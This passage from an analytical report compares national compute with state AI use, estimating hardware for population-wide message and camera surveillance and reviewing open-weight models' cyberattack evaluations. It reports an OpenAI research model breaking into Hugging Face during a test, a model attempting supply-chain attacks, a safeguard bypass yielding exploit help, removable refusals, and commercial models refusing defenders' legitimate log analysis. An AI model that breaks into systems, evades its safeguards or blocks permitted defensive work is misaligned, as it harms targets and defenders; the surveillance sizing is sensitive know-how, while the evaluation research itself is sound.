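| ChatBIT | Early Llama, 13 billion parameters | Unknown | A research paper | No |
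| PLA signature research | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | 16 H100s requested | None known | Partly |
| Ukrainian military models | Specialised, millions of parameters | Jetson Orin boards | Large-scale use | No |

Someone looking only at China's compute would have guessed correctly that its military was experimenting with AI. But a country with a hundredth of that compute could also build something like ChatBIT, which the same person would have wrongly ruled out. Russia is in the Oxford map's Compute Desert, although the census left out its domestic cloud companies. The GRU's budget and Russia's earlier influence campaigns would have been much better clues to CopyCop than the country's chip count.

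### The absence of juntas and armed groups

None of these cases involves a junta, an armed group or a very small state. Such actors may rarely use downloaded models, but their use would also be hard to detect.

A developer can see how people use the models it hosts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers eight months of influence operations, surveillance and weapons work on its models. Nobody has a similar view of models run on private servers. Researchers learned about CopyCop's model partly from its mistakes and a television interview, and about the Chinese police operation because someone pasted its reports into ChatGPT. They know about the PLA's plans because the PLA publishes tenders. A junta that bought one server without a public tender, and used it to write propaganda only for its own citizens in a language few foreign investigators read, might leave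 no such trace.

If investigators discovered one in ten of these users and five juntas were running downloaded models, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five had escaped notice. With ten juntas, the chance would still be 35%. The one-in-ten figure is only a guess, but it illustrates why the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

A small regime might also have good reasons not to bother. A government that already controls the television stations and employs loyal journalists gains little from more text. It can also hire outsiders. C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at Alethea, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has lowered costs enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns. Rybar's proposals offered such campaigns in Africa, although OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried them out. A government that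 hired such a firm would need no chips of its own, and any server would probably be in the contractor's country.

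## Estimating the hardware needed to read a whole country's messages

A handful of accelerators can process every message in a country of 10 million people, although analyzing footage from the same country's cameras would take thousands. Mass surveillance requires more computing as the number of people watched grows, so a chip count should measure a country's capacity for surveillance better than its capacity for propaganda. Puri expects limits on compute to be more effective against surveillance for the same reason, but the estimate for messages gives that expectation little support where the surveillance is of text.

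### The basic estimate

Suppose each of the 10 million people sends 50 messages a day, and an average message is 30 tokens long, or about 22 words. A model that reads all of them has to process

10,000,000 × 50 × 30 = 15 billion tokens a day

or about 174,000 per second. As plain text, that is only about 60 gigabytes a day, which would fit on a phone.

A model reads much faster than it writes because it can process many tokens of a prompt at once, and a censor needs it to write only a short verdict on each batch of messages. An estimate based on the writing speeds given earlier for the RTX 5090 and K3 would therefore greatly overstate the hardware needed.

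If one card reads 10,000 tokens per second, the government needs about 17 cards. Most data-centre cards can read faster than that with a small model. Nvidia tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128. It published only how fast the model wrote answers, but each prompt was 16 times as long as its answer, so the reading speed is 16 times the published figure.

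| Card | Input tokens per second | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 12,800 | 14 |
| H100 | 57,000 | 4 |
| B200 | 144,000 | 2 |

Another of Nvidia's tests is even closer to a censor's task. The prompts were 467 tokens long, enough for 14 messages and a short instruction, and the answers were 16 tokens. One H100 handled 79 of these requests per second, or about 37,000 tokens of input, so five H100s would be enough.

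A server with eight H100s would have more capacity than needed. Renting it at Spheron's spot price would cost about $153,000 a year, or 1.5 cents per inhabitant. The server would not visibly change any of the national measures. Without a model, the government would need about 94,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day.

### Changing the assumptions

The estimate rises from 17 cards to about 170, or 22 servers, if any one assumption is ten times less favourable, whether that is 100 million people, 500 messages each, 300 tokens per message or a reading speed of 1,000 tokens per second. Two such changes together require about 1,700 cards, and three require 17,000, which would fill a large data centre. A country of only a million people would need two cards.

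An average of 500 messages a day for everyone, including infants, is hard to believe, especially since the model has to read a message to a large group only once. A badly designed system could easily average 300 tokens per message if it sent each message to the model separately with a 270-token description of what to look for. Putting many messages in one prompt avoids most of these extra tokens.

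A model reads more slowly the more it writes. In Nvidia's test with prompts of 500 tokens and answers of 2,000, one H100 handled about 8 requests per second. A government that wanted 2,000 tokens of reasoning about every 500 tokens of messages would need 42 H100s, or six servers.

### Reading with a large model

A larger model raises the requirement less than its size suggests. Nvidia has also tested several open-weight models on B200 cards with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024. Their reading speeds give these estimates for the same 10 million people:

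| Model | Input tokens per second per card | B200 cards needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 95,000 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 49,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 46,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 11,000 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 11,000 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 9,300 | 19 |

R1 has more than 30 times as many parameters as the smallest model but needs only about ten times as many cards, because it uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. K3 uses nearly three times as many parameters for each token as R1, so it would probably need about three times as many cards.

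Engineers can do better still by optimising a system for reading. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 26,156 input tokens per second per GB200 card for R1 and V3, so seven cards could keep up. This was 3.8 times the speed on H100s, so the same job would take about 25 H100s. Speed also depends heavily on software. On the newer GB300 cards, vLLM (2026) reached 22,476 tokens per second with R1 but only 7,360 with DeepSeek-V3.2, which had not yet been optimised as well.

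A large model needs much more hardware when it reasons at length. If R1 wrote 8,192 tokens for every 1,024 tokens of messages it read, about as many as it wrote per contest problem, the government would need about 360 B200s. That is more than the largest system yet entered in MLPerf, an industry speed test, which had 288 GPUs according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*.

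A government could avoid most of this cost by having a small model read every message and pass the most suspicious 1% to R1. Four B200s could then do the long reasoning. The weakness is that any suspicious message the small model misses never reaches R1.

### Phone calls

The state has to turn speech into text before reading it. If everyone spends ten minutes a day on the phone and each call has two participants, there are 50 million minutes of conversation a day, with an average of about 35,000 calls in progress at once. At 200 tokens per minute, the transcripts come to 10 billion tokens a day, fewer than the messages contain.

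Transcription would take most of the hardware. If one card could transcribe 100 calls at once, the government would need about 350 cards, and at 1,000 calls per card it would need 35. These speeds are assumptions, but they suggest that transcribing everyone's calls would take between a rack and a small data centre. Transcribing only the calls of the 1% of people who interest the police most would take at most seven cards, even if they spoke only to people outside that group.

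### Cameras

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that watching every camera in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of 10 cents per million tokens for a good open model. That is 10 billion tokens per second.

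Estimates based on other prices are of a similar order of magnitude. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, estimates that a hosted model can analyse video for roughly 10 cents an hour, or $88 billion a year for the same cameras. Stanley also cites Willison's calculation that Google's Gemini could analyse 68,000 photographs for $1.68. At that price per photograph, Patel's scheme would cost about $8 billion.

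A country of 10 million people with about as many cameras per person as the United States would have 3 million cameras. Their video would amount to 300 million tokens per second, more than 1,700 times as many as the population's messages. At Patel's price, processing the video would cost about $950 million a year, and processing the messages would cost about $550,000.

If a small model processed picture tokens as fast as text, the video would need about 5,300 H100s or 2,100 B200s. The actual number is probably higher, because the model first has to convert each picture into tokens. Even 2,100 B200s would be half as many GPUs as Abu Dhabi's government cloud has, and they would draw several megawatts. A single rack of 72 B200s could handle about 100,000 cameras.

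China would have trouble using AI to watch all its surveillance cameras. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) puts their number at over 600 million, although no official count exists. Under Patel's assumptions, watching them all would take about a million H100s, roughly half of China's total compute by Epoch AI's estimates.

But a state can do a lot with cameras without a language model. Recognising faces takes a much smaller program, which police in many countries had before 2020. The operator could also skip frames in which nothing has changed. If that removed nine frames in ten, the country of 10 million would need about 210 B200s, or three racks.

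Patel expects the price of a given level of ability to keep falling tenfold each year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that prices have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If the hardware needed also fell tenfold a year, about 20 cards could process images from all 3 million cameras after two years. But prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or profits shrink, so the number of cards needed may fall more slowly. A government might also use the savings to check every camera once a second, which would take ten times as many cards.

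### What China does with language models

The published evidence on systems like these is mostly about China, though governments may have built others in secret. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that AI now does much of the work of online censorship. Baidu's software, which customers can install on their own servers, sorts posts into high-risk and ordinary queues, and human reviewers handle satire, coded language and other doubtful cases. Tencent's system is the closest to the one in the calculation above, because it can check group chats on workplace platforms for forbidden content.

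The police examples are less impressive. In February 2025, Hangzhou announced that DeepSeek-R1 was helping to process data in its "City Brain", a system that combines information from across the city. Police in Weiyuan County, in Gansu province, said that their DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. Ryan and colleagues think generative AI is at a fairly early stage in these systems, and warn that officials and vendors have reason to exaggerate. Cheung and Lau's finding that Chinese police mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents supports their view.

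Video can produce far more tokens than text. Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, wanted a platform that could use 2,300 video sources to detect illegal parking and gathering crowds. At Patel's rate of one frame every ten seconds, those sources would produce 230,000 tokens per second, more than all the messages of 10 million people would.

Chinese censorship still uses human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues looked at more than 100 job advertisements for them and found the most common salary was $420 to $840 a month. Even at $420, the 94,000 people needed to read every message in the example would cost about $470 million a year, about 3,000 times the cost of renting the H100 server.

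A government that downloads an open model doesn't need the developer's consent for any of this. Patel argues that if the leading companies refuse to help, it will soon be able to use an open model that is "definitely smart enough to note-take a camera feed". Hosted models don't always refuse, either. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found that ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance.

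### The cost of false flags

A cheap system is less attractive if it makes many mistakes. If the model wrongly flags 1% of 10 million people, the police have 100,000 false leads. The table shows the effect of different error rates, assuming that 1,000 people really are organising against the government and the model finds 90% of them.

| People wrongly flagged | False leads | Share of leads that are real |
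|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 47% |

Keeping the figure to 1% of people is hard because each person, at 50 messages a day, sends 18,250 a year. If a single flag makes someone a suspect and errors are independent, the model can misjudge no more than about one message in 1.8 million to stay within 1% over a year. With one error in 10,000 messages, it would flag 84% of the population in that time. A sensible operator would therefore look for people with many flags, though this helps less with people whose jokes or habits of speech repeatedly set off the model.

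A stronger model would produce fewer false leads. In the earlier estimate based on METR's time horizons, the frontier's advantage over K3.1 Pro was about 1.8-fold. If the frontier model's error rate were lower by the same factor, 100,000 false leads would fall to about 56,000, which would still leave the police with far more suspects than they could investigate properly.

Giving the weaker model more to read could help more. The 19 B200s running R1 could reread the last month of messages from all 100,000 suspects in about seven hours. If this cleared nine in ten of those wrongly flagged, 10,000 would remain. No amount of rereading would fix every error, because a message such as "see you all on Sunday" may not show whether the sender means a protest or a picnic.

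### Would a regime mind the errors?

Some governments have tolerated many errors. In Xinjiang, police used a platform that combined surveillance data and marked people as suspicious. Its early versions wrongly classified some people as high-risk, but officers had orders to follow it without question, according to Ryan and colleagues. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than a model recommends must give reasons and fill in an approval form, which presumably discourages prosecutors from correcting it.

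Other uses of surveillance are openly meant to shame or frighten people. Schneier on Security describes a man who had lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a junction, and a large billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message calling him untrustworthy. After protests against Covid restrictions in 2022, the authorities traced even protesters who had covered their faces, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. Such a visit can frighten the neighbours even if the police have the wrong person.

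Errors weaken fear as a means of control only when they become very common. In the example with a 1% error rate, over 99% of the people flagged are innocent. But an obedient citizen has a 1% chance of being flagged and an organiser has a 90% chance, so people still have good reason to obey. If the system flagged half the population, people would be afraid but would have much less reason to obey. A regime that mainly wants to discourage opposition can use a model that would be far too inaccurate for a fair investigation.

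### Access to messages, languages and police

A government can only read what it can collect. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists taking in massive amounts of data among the features that AI surveillance systems share. China's government has an advantage here, because domestic companies run the main messaging services and must police their users. A small state whose people use WhatsApp or Signal is in a much worse position, because these services use end-to-end encryption. Only the devices of the people in a conversation can decode its messages, so owning more chips would not help.

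The state could still obtain ordinary text messages and phone calls from the national telephone companies, or look through phones at checkpoints. It could also make residents install surveillance apps, as the authorities in Xinjiang did. Such an app could run a small model on the phone itself, and the state would then need hardly any accelerators.

Language is another limit. Ryan and colleagues find that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean too poorly for effective monitoring. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few for companies to see much profit in better models, so the government is paying to develop them. Part of this work is done by a laboratory in Beijing that develops models in all four languages for analysing public opinion. Censorship companies still recruit people who read Tibetan and Uyghur.

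A small state with its own language might have the same problem and less money to solve it. Fine-tuning an open-weight model would take little compute, as the national models built on Llama and Mistral show. Collecting enough text and finding people to label it may well be harder.

Someone then has to act on the flagged messages. In 2020, a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's camera system had recognised a fugitive and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. The arrest still required officers nearby. If each of 100,000 leads took two officers two days, a force of 30,000 would spend 13 working days on nothing else. Those officers could also refuse to act or warn the suspects, which is why coup forecasters care whether AI can replace people.

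### Text and video as fixed-threshold tasks

To read a population's messages, a government mostly needs a model that meets a fixed threshold of ability. If it wants to find open criticism, measure the public mood or frighten people into silence, it gains little from having the best model in the world, and its compute stock is a very poor guide to whether it can do these things. The threshold rises as people learn to use coded language, but the censor can download a better model every few months.

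Describing camera footage is also a fixed-threshold task, but there is so much footage that a country's total compute helps show whether it can describe all of it. A country with only a few dozen accelerators can search for known faces or follow selected streets, but in 2026 it cannot have a language model describe what every camera records. Total compute is also some guide to whether a state can listen to everyone's phone calls, but a poor guide to whether it can listen to those of chosen people.

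A faction planning a coup has an easier job than a secret police force, because it needs to watch only the people who could stop it. If these are 5,000 officers, judges, ministers and journalists, their messages come to 87 tokens per second, a small fraction of what a gaming card can process, and a 1% error rate produces 50 false leads. Finding a counter-plot among them is closer to an adversarial task, since experienced officers avoid putting one in writing. A frontier model might detect a suspicious change in who is talking to whom that a weaker one would miss, but the faction could also have a few trusted people read the flagged messages from all 5,000 accounts.

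## Cyber operations with open-weight models

The best open-weight models can attack a simulated computer network about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Researchers have measured cyberattacks more carefully than any other coercive use of AI. Attacking a network is adversarial, unlike reading a population's messages, so whether a weaker model is good enough depends on who defends the network and what tools they have.

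### AISI's July 2026 study

The figure of four to seven months comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models. The models first attempted 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI rates 18 as solvable by someone with a technical background but little security experience, and 8 as needing an expert with at least ten years' experience.

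GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a long attack that the model had to plan and carry out by itself. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. The range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

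AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks to test them on. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep following a long plan.

In tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag may well have shrunk since then, but the evidence is limited. The 2025 range comes from internal tests without a public breakdown by model, as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a paper on decisions to release or withhold models.

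### What an attack costs

A run on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. One Opus run cost as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs, though V4-Pro doesn't get as far. The short tasks allow a fairer comparison, because AISI could include only those that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

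At these prices, a poor attacker who is willing to trust a host needs no hardware. One who wants secrecy needs a server, because a gaming card would not be enough to run a model of this kind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on machines it rented, which had H200, B200 and B300 cards, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

A server with eight B300s running Kimi K3 could process 100 million tokens in about 34 minutes if it reached SemiAnalysis's figure of 6,083 tokens per second per card, which counts tokens read as well as written. The rent would be about $31 at Spheron's price. A single attack would be slower because each step has to wait for the one before. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would take less than six hours and cost about $310, so the server could make four attempts a day.

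The server is probably a small part of the cost of a real operation. Commey notes that AISI's prices leave out the operators' pay and the work of getting access to the target.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest tasks

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests when it came out in July 2026, but was well behind the best closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives a figure of 76% for the closed models.

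| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks solved at the most severe level | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress on The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Completed runs on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the two most reliable |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how much control its exploits gain over the target. At the most severe level, the attacker can run any code on the target. Because the model is given each flaw's location, the test does not measure its ability to find new flaws.

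UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and they ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. They still concluded from that one success that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, once someone has given it network access.

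### How a short lag can coexist with a wide gap

As with general ability, a lag measured in months can hide a recent jump by closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as February's Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. But GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview, released only two months after Opus 4.6, scored 57%.

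In another example, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April, and K3 completed it in July. Open-weight models were only about three months behind in achieving a first success, but K3 was still far behind the best closed models in reliability.

The size of the gap also depends on how hard the task is. CAISI rates models on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose the open-weight model is 400 points behind:

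| Frontier model's success rate | Open-weight model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |

The open-weight model would usually fail at a task that the frontier model solves half the time. A long attack contains easy and hard steps, and its success depends on the hard ones. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps of the simulated attack, The Last Ones, take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done much less than half the work.

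The Decoder suggests that distillation may have widened K3's gap. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so such answers would have taught K3 programming and general knowledge but little about exploits. This is only a hypothesis, and it would not explain GLM-5.2, which CAISI found to be about six months behind in general ability but only four in cyber.

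### Results since July

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, measured the gap with Epoch AI's own index of cyber ability. In October, they found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. This lag is longer than Epoch AI's four-month estimate for general ability. It is also at the upper end of AISI's July range, so it is not evidence that the lag was still shrinking.

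K3.1 Pro was then a large improvement. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to attack computers before release. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Anthropic's model, released in June, on three new simulated networks, all better protected than The Last Ones. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same while the abilities available to everyone have grown.

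*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the new networks had antivirus software running on every machine. Faisal puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Closed models have also improved. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* contains results from a harder test on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the higher "elite" category.

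Zero Energy, the hardest network AISI has built, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models stay five to seven months behind closed ones, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between February and April 2027. But AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the closed models' latest jumps.

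### Networks that someone is watching

The Last Ones has no defenders who respond to an attack, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. This favours the weaker model, which can make up for a low success rate by trying again. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt needs 22 independent attempts to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker with a 70% chance per attempt needs only two.

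On a real network, somebody may notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the share of failed attempts that the defenders notice, the attacker's chance of getting in before being shut out is

chance = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

The table uses the success rates on The Last Ones of K3 and the most reliable closed model. It assumes the attacker keeps trying until one side wins.

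| Failed attempts that defenders notice | K3 (10% per attempt) | Best closed model (70% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 69% | 98% |
| 20% | 36% | 92% |
| 50% | 18% | 82% |
| All | 10% | 70% |

The weaker model is a severe handicap against alert defenders, but if nobody is watching, the attacker needs only more time and some money to rent compute. Real defences would probably also lower both models' success rates, and an attack that fails once may fail the same way again, so the numbers are only illustrative.

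The tests may also understate how useful open-weight models are to attackers compared with closed ones. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, as a determined attacker might. The evaluators switched off the closed models' external safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, which ordinary customers can't do. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open-weight model than from a more capable closed model that refuses. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, and anyone with the weights can remove the remaining refusals.

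Safeguards can obstruct defenders as well. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model broke into parts of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an internal test. According to Commey, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

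### Who has to wait for a withheld model

Keeping a powerful model closed is supposed to delay attackers, but it also delays defenders who can't get the model. Commey's paper offers a simple way to compare the two. Each group looks for a substitute, for example by stealing the weights, training its own model or waiting for a foreign release. The chance that a group has found one after *t* years is

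chance = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, so the average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Releasing the weights at the start would have given access to the other 39% of attackers and the other 50% of defenders.

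With these numbers, withholding the model keeps it from more defenders than sophisticated attackers. But a casual attacker with no other way to get such a model gains the most from its release. Defenders may also find the model less useful than attackers do, which can reverse the result. Commey's rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. AISI's lag can't replace them because it is the time between two releases, not the time a particular ministry or criminal group takes to get a usable model.

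A head start only helps defenders who use it in time. Commey gives the chance that a defender with early access finishes deploying protection before an attacker finds a substitute and before everyone gets the model:

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)*T*))

Here λ is the attacker's rate, μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, and *T* is the length of the head start in years. If *T* is half a year, close to the measured cyber lag, the chance is 60% with Commey's main values, where deployment takes about five months on average. If deployment takes two years on average, the chance falls to 18%.

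### A frontier power and a badly defended ministry

The lag of open-weight models behind frontier models hurts a small state most when it attacks a frontier power, because its targets have the newer models and the staff to watch for intruders. The United States also has Gold Eagle, a clearing house announced by the White House in July 2026, which reports flaws found with AI to the operators of important systems. No published figures yet show how quickly the operators fix them.

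Security fixes can help attackers, because a developer may publish a fix's source code before users receive the update, and the code reveals the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to write working exploits from such fixes for six releases of Firefox. Each cost roughly $1,000, enough to rent a B300 server for about 18 hours. An attacker with a second-best model can therefore exploit flaws that someone found with a better model, but only until users update.

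An exploit is only part of an attack. Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the victim of the Firefox exploit would first have to visit the attacker's website. In early autumn, Lambert had argued that the release of GLM-5.3 had caused little visible harm. By the end of October, after many serious flaws had come to light in widely used software, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it.

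A faction attacking its own country's ministries faces a much easier task. The nearest evidence is UK AISI and CAISI's conclusion about K3, which applies to small, weakly defended networks. Its main condition is that the attacker already has access, which is hard for a foreigner to get but not for a faction whose members work in the ministry. If the ministry installs updates months late, old flaws stay open and the attacker has less need for a model that can find new ones. If nobody reads the alerts, the faction's situation is close to the one in the top row of the table on failed attempts, where the better model's only advantage is speed.

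The ministry could download the same model to look for its own weaknesses. But when both sides get the weights on the same day, whoever uses them first has the advantage. Papadatos, a critic of open release, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. A ministry that needs a year to approve new software would probably be slow to adapt too.

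The faction would lose much of its advantage if foreign defenders protected the ministry with the best closed model. That model would run abroad, so the protection would depend little on the country's own chips. But the government would have to ask for help early enough for it to arrive before the coup, and an official who belongs to the faction could block the request.

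## US orders of 2025 and 2026 and the access they could cut off

A ministry that relies on a foreign company's closed model can suddenly lose access to it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two best models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. In January 2025 the department had issued a much broader rule on chips and model weights, but it exempted open-weight models.

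### The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last days in office. Earlier American controls had covered chips and the machines that make them. The framework also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Eighteen close allies would have had preferential access, countries under an arms embargo would have had almost none, and all others would have faced a cap on the computing power they could import.

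A company would have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations. Open weights were exempt because American export controls do not apply to published software. Requiring a licence for open weights would have achieved little anyway, since anyone could already download them.

The rule also exempted some closed models. According to the National Law Review, no licence was necessary for a model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. The logic is easy to see, because there is little point in keeping a model from a country that can download a better one. In effect, the rule worked like this:

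threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model

If a developer published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, companies could export closed models trained with up to that many operations without a licence, and the US government would not have to change the rule.

A similar clause exempted models built by further training an open-weight model, unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. In the same example, this limit would rise to 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

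The exemption would therefore have grown with the compute used to train open models, which is only a rough guide to their ability. At six operations per active parameter per token, the initial training of DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. An American company could have built the same model, kept it closed and exported it without a licence. Kimi K3 would have raised the threshold only if Moonshot had trained it on more than about 160 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as V3. Open models could thus have improved a lot without exempting any more closed ones.

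CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that if a foreign developer trained an advanced model on American-controlled hardware, the weights came under American export controls unless the developer published them. As a side effect, this gave middle-tier countries a reason to use open source as an "escape hatch". Gomes calls the exemption a paradox because it left most open-source AI outside the controls. The exemption is a serious flaw if the controls were meant to keep capable AI away from certain countries, but less of one if they were meant to stop those countries from building large clusters or getting the very best closed models.

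The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so it had little effect on access. If it had stayed in force, it would have directly limited most countries' stock of compute. A ministry in one of those countries could still have downloaded R1 and run it on chips it already had.

### Nineteen days without Fable

The rescission left the government's legal powers intact. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them in a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including those working in the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had found a way around the safeguards, which gave users unrestricted help with finding unknown flaws and writing exploits.

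Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A second letter on 26 June allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos, the more specialised model, but not Fable. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable returned internationally the next day, with tighter safeguards.

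Access to the models changed without any chips being moved. France had practically the same data centres throughout, but its companies could use Fable on 11 June, couldn't on 13 June, and could again on 1 July. Even users in the United States, which has 72% of the world's AI compute, lost both models for a time. Customers who reached the models through a large cloud company lost access too. The order applied to Anthropic whichever platform delivered its models, so a cloud region full of H100s in the customer's own country would have made no difference.

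The exceptions of 26 June depended on whom the American government trusted, and they were not based on compute either. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to use selective access as a bargaining tool, for example by asking a country to limit its cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted terms of this kind in its AI partnership with the United States.

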